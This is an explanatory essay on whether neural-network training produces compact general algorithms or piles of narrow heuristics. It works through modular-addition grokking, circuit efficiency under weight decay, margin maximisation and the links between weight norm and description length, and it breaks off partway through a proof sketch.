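# Whether gradient descent favours compact general algorithms or accumulations of shallow heuristics

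## What counts as a general algorithm, a heuristic and a memorised answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The network multiplies its input numbers by weights, sums the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It repeats this layer by layer to produce its output numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over thousands or millions of steps until the outputs fit a set of examples.

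Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples in different ways. The network may store an answer for each example, add up narrow rules of thumb, or carry out a short procedure that covers every case. Researchers disagree about which kind of solution training tends to produce, partly because words like "simple" and "rule" have several meanings.

### What training adjusts and what it charges for

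For a task with a fixed list of possible answers, the network gives each answer a score called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. Assigning probability 1 to every correct answer gives a loss of 0, while assigning equal probabilities to 113 answers gives ln 113, about 4.73. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

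Practitioners commonly train with weight decay, which penalises large weights by adding half the squared parameter norm, times a constant, to the loss. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes how this penalty balances against cross-entropy. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, but this normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The paper applies this to circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. One network can hold several circuits for the same task, with their logits added together.

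### Three ways to add modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 90 is 150, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough to list in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller network of the kind used in today's language models, on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) and kept the rest for testing.

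The crudest solution is a lookup table. A complete table has 12,769 entries, but a network trained on 3,830 pairs can fill in only those. On any other pair, a pure table does no better than guessing, which is right one time in 113. However, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks on the same task with a modulus of 23 and found that a network still at the memorising stage also got (b, a) right if it had been trained on (a, b), because its architecture treats the two inputs interchangeably.

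Partial rules can together select the right answer even when no single rule does. For example, the answer to 27 + 34 must be odd, because one number is odd and the other is even. A number in the twenties plus one in the thirties is between 50 and 68, and a number from 25 to 29 plus one from 30 to 34 is between 55 and 63. Last digits of 7 and 4 give a last digit of 1. If each rule adds one point to the logit of every answer it permits, 61 gets four points, while answers such as 51 and 57 get three.

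Rules like these fail on some inputs. Because 113 is odd, subtracting it turns an even total odd and an odd total even, so the parity rule is right on the 6,441 pairs whose total is below 113 and wrong on the other 6,328. For example, 60 and 90 are both even, but their total is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37, which is odd. A further rule about when totals wrap around can correct this, but the last-digit rule then needs its own correction. A heuristic here means a narrow rule that is right or helpful on some of the inputs and whose output adds to that of other rules.

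Nanda and colleagues found neither of these in their trained network. It used trigonometry:

1. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place every number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113. Moving on by 113 leads back to the same point, so the subtraction takes care of itself. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle for each n.
2. Add the two angles. With w = 2πk/113, the identities are cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
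3. For each candidate answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). It reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.
4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the results. The sum is the logit of c.

With k = 14, the number 60 is 49/113 of the way round the circle (14 × 60 is 840, which leaves 49 after dividing by 113) and 90 is 17/113 of the way round. These add up to 66/113, which is the position of 37. But 29 and 45 are only 1/113 of a turn away and score 0.998, compared with 1 for 37. Using more frequencies widens that margin. The main network in the study used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Weighted equally, they give 37 a score of 5, while 29 and 45 drop to about 1.4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, reach about 2.6.

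A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the real network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70%.

### The third outcome

A lookup table fails a test on unseen pairs. The test does not separate partial rules from the circle procedure, however, since a large enough set of rules also gets unseen pairs right. Both count as generalising, so the familiar contrast between memorising and generalising does not distinguish them.

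*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and concluded that they used neither a robust algorithm nor stored answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (single units) per layer were enough to produce correct results. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers; others respond to a range or a remainder of one of the operands. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by about 29 percentage points on average on the prompts where that rule applies, and by less on other prompts. Overlapping rules would produce such a partial drop, because the remaining ones still favour the right answer. However, the models read a number of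 up to three digits as a single symbol, which leaves few separate digits for column addition to work on.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training pairs and switched to the circle procedure much later, with a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking. This is good evidence that training can replace stored answers with a rule, but much weaker evidence that it would replace many working heuristics with one algorithm. A table of stored answers fails on new pairs and has to grow with every training example. A good collection of heuristics has neither problem, so whatever displaced the table might leave the heuristics in place. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 of training to step 143,000. They found that heuristics accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at every stage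 and gradually converged on the final set. Step 23,000 was the first saved version they found to be good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier mechanism, but no algorithm replaced the heuristics afterwards.

### Counting bits

The length of a procedure is usually measured in bits. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols. A one-line program can print ten thousand digits that repeat 0001, but almost certainly no program that short could print the results of ten thousand coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. No program can compute this length for every sequence, and it depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant that does not grow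 with the data. Practical work uses a cruder measure, the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given that hypothesis, which amounts to listing the hypothesis's errors.

Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full table for addition modulo 113, which covers 12,769 pairs of inputs, takes about 87,000 bits. The formula (a + b) mod 113 takes fewer than 100 bits in an ordinary programming language, and neither it nor the table leaves any errors. A set of rules that narrowed every sum to two equally likely answers would still need one bit per pair to identify the right answer, or 12,769 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rules. Adding another rule shortens the total description only if it saves more bits in identifying the answers than it takes to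 state.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization*, set out the same code for networks, which adds the number of bits for the weights to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels. The second term is the cross-entropy loss, summed instead of averaged, and it is the only term that plain gradient descent directly reduces. Weight decay penalises large weights, which is not obviously the same as penalising bits. The first term is also awkward to define, because the number of bits depends on how finely one rounds the weights, and that choice shifts the trade-off between the two terms.

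### Simple functions and clumsy networks

A network that stored all 12,769 answers would still compute addition modulo 113, a very simple function, but its mechanism would be far longer than necessary. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) formalises this distinction between function and mechanism by defining a function's description length as that of the shortest hypothesis that yields it, regardless of how complex a particular network is. Evidence that training favours simple functions therefore does not establish that it favours simple mechanisms, or vice versa.

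The cross-entropy loss depends only on a network's outputs, so the loss alone cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with y = |x|. A person can build a small ReLU network for this function in which a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Lehman and Stanley write that most networks trained from scratch do not arrive at this form and do not extend the curve systematically outside the training interval.

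*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked, and the other came from gradient descent on the finished image. In the bred network, changing one weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while comparable changes in the trained network mostly distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals "fractured", meaning that one concept is split among several disconnected mechanisms. A single image is a toy case, but it shows that a network can fit its target perfectly without having a unified mechanism.

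### One algorithm or five heuristics?

The circle procedure puts some strain on these definitions. It adds up contributions from five frequencies, much as the partial rules add up points.

The strain is mild for the version described above, because each frequency alone gives its top score to the right answer on all 12,769 pairs. The extra frequencies repeat a procedure that is already complete. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a network can solve the task with one frequency, but with margins so small that training rarely produces such a network. The number of frequencies needed for comfortable margins grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

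A close variant is harder to classify. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the angle-adding procedure the Clock and found that some networks instead take the midpoint of the two points on the circle, a procedure they named the Pizza. The Pizza's score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 59, a Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right when cut down to one circle and 91.4% with three, while a Clock network with three got 100%. A single Pizza circle therefore behaves like a heuristic, because it works on a recognisable part of the inputs and fails on the rest.

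Single neurons look even less algorithmic. He et al. show that each neuron's contribution mixes the right signal with noise that depends on the neuron's offset on the circle. The noise cancels only when many neurons' contributions are added together, a process they call majority voting. Even when the noise cancels perfectly, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one.

One way to distinguish a general algorithm from a collection of heuristics is by description length. Every circle uses the same formula with a different k, so once the formula is written down, specifying another of the 56 distinct frequencies takes only about 6 bits. Writing down a parity rule, however, doesn't shorten the description of a range rule. McCracken and colleagues go further and describe both Clock and Pizza with one template, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of near-equivalent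 candidates and the overlap of the sets identifies the answer. By this standard, the trigonometric solution is one general algorithm with built-in redundancy, and adding up votes doesn't by itself make a solution a collection of heuristics.

The verdict depends on someone having noticed the template. A researcher who sorted the same neurons by eye could easily have reported a bag of heuristics. The same doubt applies to the language models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, whose range and remainder rules may share a formula that no one has found yet.

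### The two arguments

The case for compactness runs as follows.

- **C1.** For many tasks there is a short procedure that covers every case, and the network is able to carry it out.
- **C2.** This procedure costs less than stored answers, or than many narrow rules, at the same training loss.
- **C3.** Among solutions that fit the data, training favours the cheaper ones, whether through weight decay, the architecture or the shape of the loss.
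- **C4.** Small downhill steps can lead to the cheap solution from an ordinary starting point.
- Hence, with enough training, a general algorithm displaces the alternatives.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay that treats training as a search for short programs, attributes C2 to reuse, arguing that an algorithm is compact because the same parts serve many inputs. On C3, it acknowledges that the evidence so far does not show a consistent bias towards simplicity.

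The case for accumulation starts from the single training step.

- **A1.** Each step of gradient descent lowers the present loss, whatever the change makes easier or harder later.
- **A2.** A narrow rule lowers the loss as soon as it exists, while a fragment of a general procedure often does not.
- **A3.** Once the rules jointly get most answers right, little loss remains, and the gradient that could build something better fades.
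- **A4.** Nothing merges rules that already work, since two mechanisms that agree on the right answer leave no error to correct.
- Hence a trained network is largely a sum of heuristics, and further training mostly adds to them or adjusts them.

Modular addition satisfies all four premises of the compactness argument, but only when the general algorithm is compared with a lookup table, the weakest possible rival. The language-model results are consistent with A2 and A4 but prove neither, because nobody has shown that those models could have learned a more compact arithmetic circuit. The sharpest conflict is between C3 and A4. Weight decay penalises every weight in every overlapping rule, so it pushes the network to merge those rules wherever one shared mechanism would do the same work with a smaller norm. A4 then holds only if this pressure is too weak to move the network across the region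 between the two solutions.

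## Circuit efficiency: how weight decay can replace memorised answers with a general rule

Grokking is the best-studied case of training replacing one working solution with another. In grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported this on small arithmetic tasks. The network makes no training errors during the delay, so correcting errors cannot explain the change.

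### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues trained their modulo-113 network for 40,000 epochs, each consisting of one pass through the training data and one weight update. Accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs. To find out what had changed before then, they computed two losses throughout training, based on the five frequencies that the finished network used. The restricted loss is computed with only those frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the circle procedure forms. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circle procedure for answers it had previously stored.

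These two curves divide the run into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the five frequencies. During circuit formation, up to epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rises, the restricted loss starts to fall and the sum of squared weights shrinks, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. During cleanup, up to epoch 14,000, the test loss suddenly drops, the sum of squared weights falls sharply and the embedding and output weights concentrate on a few frequencies. The circle procedure was therefore in place well before the test loss dropped. Test accuracy had stayed low because the memorising part of the network was still adding wrong scores on unseen pairs.

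Four more runs from different random starting weights also finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. The method depends on hindsight, because researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Anyone who did not know which five frequencies to look for would have seen only two flat loss curves and a slowly shrinking norm.

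Without weight decay or some other regularisation (any device that discourages complicated solutions), the network did not grok, and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no circle procedure formed. Grokking also depended on the amount of data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues suggested that this is because the complexity of a memorised solution grows with the training set while that of a general one stays constant, so at some size the general one must become simpler.

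### Why stored answers become expensive

Varma and colleagues turned this suggestion into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm, and they argue that three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. The task allows both a memorising circuit, which fails on unseen examples, and a general circuit, which does not.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
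3. The general circuit is slower to learn.

The memorising circuit grows first and fits the training data. Once the general circuit has begun to form, the network can produce the same logits with a smaller weight norm by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. Each small step in this shift lowers the sum of the cross-entropy and the weight penalty, so gradient descent continues the shift even though training accuracy is already perfect.

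Their argument for the second ingredient considers what happens when one example is added to the training set. If the network already predicts the example correctly, the same weights still work and their norm doesn't need to grow. Otherwise, the norm must increase to fit the example. A general circuit always predicts the new example correctly, while a memorising circuit nearly always fails to, so memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows.

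A rough calculation shows when a general circuit needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation. Suppose that each stored answer needs its own weights, with squared norm m², and that a general circuit with equally large logits has squared norm G². Storing D answers then takes a squared norm of Dm², which equals G² when D = G²/m². Varma and colleagues call this value of D the critical dataset size. Below it, memorising needs the smaller norm and a network should not grok. Weight decay multiplies both squared norms by the same coefficient, so its strength should affect how fast the network switches from memorising to the general circuit but not the critical dataset size.

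### How two circuits share a logit

A more efficient circuit does not necessarily take over completely. To work out how a network should divide its norm among circuits, Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which each circuit has an adjustable strength w and a norm of w^(1/κ) × P, where P is the fixed norm it needs at strength 1. The exponent comes from plain ReLU networks with κ layers and no bias terms (constants added to each sum), where multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A deep network can therefore double its logits with a small increase in each weight.

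For example, a general circuit with P = 1 and a memorising circuit with P = 2 might together produce a total logit of 1. If the circuits use separate weights, their squared norms add, so the weight decay penalty is proportional to w^(2/κ) + 4(1 − w)^(2/κ), where w is the general circuit's share of the logit.

| General / memorising share | Penalty, κ = 1 | Penalty, κ = 2 | Penalty, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
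| 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| 0 / 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

For κ = 1 the penalty is w² + 4(1 − w)². Its slope, 2w − 8(1 − w), is zero at w = 0.8, so the best solution keeps some of the memorising circuit. This happens because, with squaring, a small increase in a circuit's strength adds almost nothing to the penalty when the strength is near zero, but much more when it is large. For κ = 2 the penalty is the straight line w + 4(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 1, where only the general circuit remains. For larger κ the penalty curve is concave, so any mixture has a higher penalty than the straight line between the two pure solutions.

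These results agree with a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits with identical logits on the training data. The theorem covers penalties on any power q of the weights, including ordinary weight decay, where q = 2. The training loss depends only on the total logit, so the penalty alone determines how much strength each circuit gets. If κ is at least q, every circuit whose P is above the minimum gets zero strength. If κ is smaller, the strengths are proportional to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)). With q = 2 and κ = 1 the exponent is −2, so a circuit with twice the P of another gets a quarter of the strength, which is a split of 0.8 to 0.2.

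They then trained this model by gradient descent with κ = 1.2, for which the formula gives a split of 8/9 to 1/9. To make the general circuit slow to learn, they wrote each strength as a product of two trainable factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so when one factor starts at 0, the strength initially grows at a rate proportional to the square of the other. A circuit whose factors start at 0 and 0.005 grows 40,000 times more slowly at first than one whose factors start at 0 and 1. The general circuit became noticeable by about step 2,500 and then displaced most of the memorising circuit, and the test loss fell late, as it does in grokking. When they raised the parameter norm the general circuit needed from 1 to 4, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at equal speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough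 to produce the delayed fall, but it starts with both circuits already defined, whereas real networks have to build them.

### Tests on real networks

To measure how much norm memorising requires, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with completely random labels. No rule can predict random labels, so all of the norm in such a network must be used for memorising. They also trained networks on large sets of correct labels and kept those in which the circle procedure accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting weights. At a given logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the general networks needed the same norm at every size. However, the results varied widely, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some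 general ones.

The most surprising prediction in "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" is that grokking can be reversed. The researchers took networks that had learned the full set of 12,769 pairs perfectly and continued training them on a small subset. Below a critical subset size, memorising the answers requires smaller weights than the general rule does, so weight decay should push the network back to memorising, even though it still gets every remaining example right. The experiment confirmed this effect, which they named ungrokking. Test accuracy fell sharply from 100% to nearly zero once the subset was below a threshold size, and the curves of accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. They repeated the test on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, and in most of them the threshold again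 did not depend on weight decay.

Ungrokking is strong evidence because the rival explanations of the time give little reason to expect it. If a network reached the general solution by wandering at random among equally good solutions, or by escaping from a bad starting point, removing correct examples from its training data should not make it return to memorised answers.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, which allows for a stable mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to a middling test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory had allowed for this outcome but did not require it. Many other runs paused at a middling accuracy and then moved on. One network with 1,532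 training pairs rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then reached 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had learned an even more efficient version of the general circuit.

The critical size also depended on where training started. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified", because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

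Other experiments support the claim that weight decay mainly affects how quickly networks generalise, but only within a range of decay strengths. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97 and ten runs per setting. All runs grokked at decay strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average time fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 across that range. None grokked at 0.01 or below. Only 3 of 10 did at 2.0 and none at 5.0, where the penalty was too strong. An earlier result fits the claim less well. With a modulus of 53 and 30% of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalised at a decay of 1 but did at a decay of 5. If decay affects only speed, the networks with a decay of 1 should have generalised eventually, so perhaps they needed more training.

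### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, because other researchers had already seen networks grok without it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain weight decay's role differently. They found that once a network gets every training example right, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the existing weights, which enlarges the logits without changing any prediction.

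The scaling eventually causes rounding errors. Computing a probability requires adding up the exponentials of all the logits, and standard 32-bit numbers cannot register an addition of less than about 0.00000012 to 1. A wrong answer therefore stops affecting the sum when its logit is more than about 16 below the correct one. When this happens to every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, the gradient through the correct answer disappears and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this rounding error, called absorption, from underflow, in which an exponential itself rounds to zero.

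They tested the idea by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, and called the result StableMax. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 without weight decay, had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax. With StableMax it grokked, even as its weight norm rose substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of every gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. They argue that weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which the scaling pushes them.

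This refutes the claim that a network needs weight decay, or a shrinking norm, to grok. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because efficiency is the logit obtained per unit of norm and can increase while the norm grows, provided the logits grow faster. The second experiment fits the efficiency account fairly well, because a network that cannot lower its loss by enlarging its weights has to get larger margins from weights of roughly the same size.

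Grokking can also occur with penalties other than ordinary weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition under a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, while the usual norm, based on squares, increased. The theorem behind the toy model also covers this penalty, with efficiency defined as logit per unit of the penalised norm. However, Nanda and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on their transformer at three strengths and never saw grokking.

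Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking below the critical dataset size, without weight decay and with a rising weight norm. Their networks learned addition and subtraction modulo 107 by distillation: they were trained partly to match the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. With 20% of the pairs, ordinary training failed to generalise after 30,000 steps, while distillation succeeded quickly.

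This objection to the efficiency account is weaker than it looks. The teacher's probabilities contain information about a rule it has already found, so the student does not have to discover the rule from the labels. Without a teacher or weight decay, a network trained on 30% of the pairs did not grok within 15,000 steps, although Singh and colleagues used StableMax. Their critical size is also a different quantity from the one in the efficiency account. They place it at about 25% of the pairs because networks trained on less did not generalise in the time allowed, whereas the network that Varma and colleagues trained on 12% of the pairs generalised after some 18 million epochs. Twenty per cent of the pairs modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, which is probably enough for the general rule to be more efficient than stored answers.

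*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that a small norm is a consequence of generalising rather than its cause. It attributes much of the effect of weight decay to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. When weights are small, the same update changes the network more. Resetting the weights to a fixed norm throughout training gave fast and reliable generalisation.

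Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the weight norm more precisely. They first recorded the norm at which freely trained networks grok, which for a given task and decay strength varied by only 1% to 2% as the amount of training data changed. They then trained networks with the norm held at chosen multiples of that value. The networks grokked at every norm tested, so generalising does not require a particular norm, but the time they needed grew exponentially with the norm, about 19-fold over the range. This effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard size and so loosens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the logits. Even when the total norm is fixed, a more efficient circuit keeps its advantage because it gives larger logits at that norm.

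### The pull towards large margins

Varma and colleagues suggest that another effect favours efficient circuits when there is no weight decay, and they point to earlier work on margins. A network's margin on an example is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and its margin on a dataset is the smallest of these. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so to compare networks fairly, we divide the margin by the weight norm raised to the power L, where L is the number of layers in a plain network. This normalised margin is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

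Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that training raises the normalised margin even without weight decay. Their theorem covers networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power, trained with cross-entropy or a similar loss. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, while the norm of the weights grows without limit. The theory therefore predicts a rising norm during generalisation.

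The pull is weak because the gradient fades as the loss falls. In experiments on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, compared with 0.0012 when the learning rate was raised as the loss fell. This may be why grokking without weight decay is slow and hard to elicit. Rounding errors can also stop the process before it makes much progress. The theorem does not explain the StableMax runs, because it requires a loss that shrinks exponentially as the logits grow, and the StableMax loss shrinks much more slowly. It also guarantees only that the weights approach a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum, which need not be the best solution.

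For modular addition, the general algorithm has the largest margin. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* for networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer that squares its inputs. In every maximum-margin solution, each neuron uses a single frequency, as in the circle procedure. Because the proof uses the complete set of pairs, it compares the trigonometric solution with every other way such a network could fill in the whole table, including any collection of partial rules. Grokking experiments compare the general algorithm only with memorised training answers. But a large margin does not imply a small number of parts, since the maximum-margin network uses every available frequency, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined used 5 out of 56.

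A preference for small norms or large margins can also lead away from the right rule, depending on the task. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied networks that start with large weights and train with slight weight decay. They proved that such a network first settles on one type of solution and then, after a time proportional to the logarithm of the initial scale divided by the decay strength, switches sharply to solutions that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin. They treat this switch as a change from training with fixed internal features to training with learned ones. In a simple linear task whose true rule used 3 out of 100,000 inputs, the late solutions tended to use few inputs, and the network grokked. In another task, whose true rule used many inputs at once, the network reached 100% test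 accuracy early but later dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance, while still fitting its training data. They call this drop misgrokking.

### Many circuits instead of two

Varma and colleagues warn that their explanation relies on a gap between two clusters of circuits. In modular addition, the memorising circuits are inefficient but learned quickly, while the general ones are efficient but learned slowly. They expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define in those tasks, because no single circuit gets all the training examples right.

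The formula in Varma and colleagues' toy model suggests that weight decay can preserve redundant heuristics, although they did not apply the model to heuristics. Take four heuristics that give identical logits on the training examples, each with a penalty of P = 1 for producing a logit of 1. If one of them supplies the whole logit of 1, the penalty is 1. If each supplies a quarter, the penalty is 4 × (1/4)^(2/κ), which is 0.25 for κ = 1, so weight decay favours keeping all four. A general algorithm with P = 0.6 would have a smaller penalty than any one heuristic for the same logit, yet the best solution would give it only 41% of the logit and leave the other 59% with the heuristics, and this redundancy would survive weight decay of any strength.

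For κ = 4, sharing the logit among four heuristics doubles the penalty to 2, so the best solution uses a single circuit, but that solution can be hard to reach. Suppose that a heuristic with P = 2 supplies the whole logit, at a penalty of 4, and that a general circuit with P = 1 starts to replace it. When the general circuit supplies 1% of the logit, the penalty rises to 4.08. It peaks at 4.12 when the circuit's share is about 6%, and falls below 4 only when the share passes 22%. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore push the general circuit back to zero while its share is small, even though replacing the heuristic completely would cut the penalty to 1. For κ = 1 there is no such barrier, and the first 1% lowers the penalty to 3.92.

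In the toy model, accumulated heuristics can therefore survive in two ways. When κ is small, they can produce the output together with little weight-decay penalty. An established heuristic can also block a better replacement if κ is large. Experiments on modular addition show some advantage for the solution already in place. When Varma and colleagues trained on small datasets, networks that started from a general solution always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so ordinary training had missed a better solution.

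Both calculations leave out features that could favour a general algorithm. Real heuristics cover different parts of the inputs, so several may be needed to do what one algorithm does, and their weight-decay penalties then add up with no reduction from sharing. Real circuits also share weights, which can let a new circuit grow out of parts the network already uses. Random starting weights may help as well, because the frequencies a network ends up using for modular addition are typically those that were strongest at the start, so the general circuit does not have to grow from exactly zero. How much weight decay does to merge a language model's heuristics depends on the sizes of these effects. The value of κ is also uncertain, because the rule that equates it with the number of layers holds for plain networks but not for transformers, whose skip connections let a signal bypass layers.

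## Whether small weights mean short programs

Under the efficiency account, weight decay favours the circuit that produces the required logits with the smallest norm. That circuit need not have the shortest description, because a small weight can take many bits to write down. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but writing it as the fraction 1,117/50,000 takes far more bits than writing 1/10. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a network could hide memorised information in the later digits of small weights, with almost no increase in the norm.

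*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, weight norm and description length agree in the limit of very complex functions. This generally supports C2, the premise that a compact procedure needs a smaller weight norm than the alternatives.

### What the theorem states

The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly until they halt, whereas an ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer's working memory grows by one position on each pass, so it can run any computer program. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, such as 0.1, within a fixed range. This limits the number of bits each weight can hold, so extra information can't be hidden in later digits.

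Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem concerns the smallest sum of squared weights among all looped transformers that compute this function on every input. Divided by δ², this sum is asymptotically equal to K/log₂K, meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K grows. The same formula holds for the sum of absolute weights divided by δ, because in the limit nearly all the non-zero weights of the minimising network have size δ, so either scaled sum is approximately the number of non-zero weights.

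The first half of the proof turns weights into a program:

1. Delete every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. If N non-zero weights remain, they feed at most N neurons.
2. List the non-zero weights. Giving the position of each takes about log₂N bits, and all the other details together take a number of bits proportional to the norm term.
3. Add a fixed program that reads the list and simulates the network.

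The total is about N log₂N bits. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum of squares, so a small sum means few non-zero weights and a short program. This half of the argument applies to every network of this kind, however it was trained. It concerns the network's mechanism as well as the function it computes, because the list describes the network's own weights.

The second half turns a program into weights. A fixed network can act as an interpreter for any program in its memory, and its norm does not depend on the program's length. To store the program without adding much to the norm, Musat encodes it in the positions of the non-zero weights. A single non-zero weight in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can occupy any of a million positions, so its position alone encodes almost 20 bits. A program of n bits becomes a large table, mostly zeros, in which each non-zero weight encodes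 roughly log₂n bits. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the table cell by cell.

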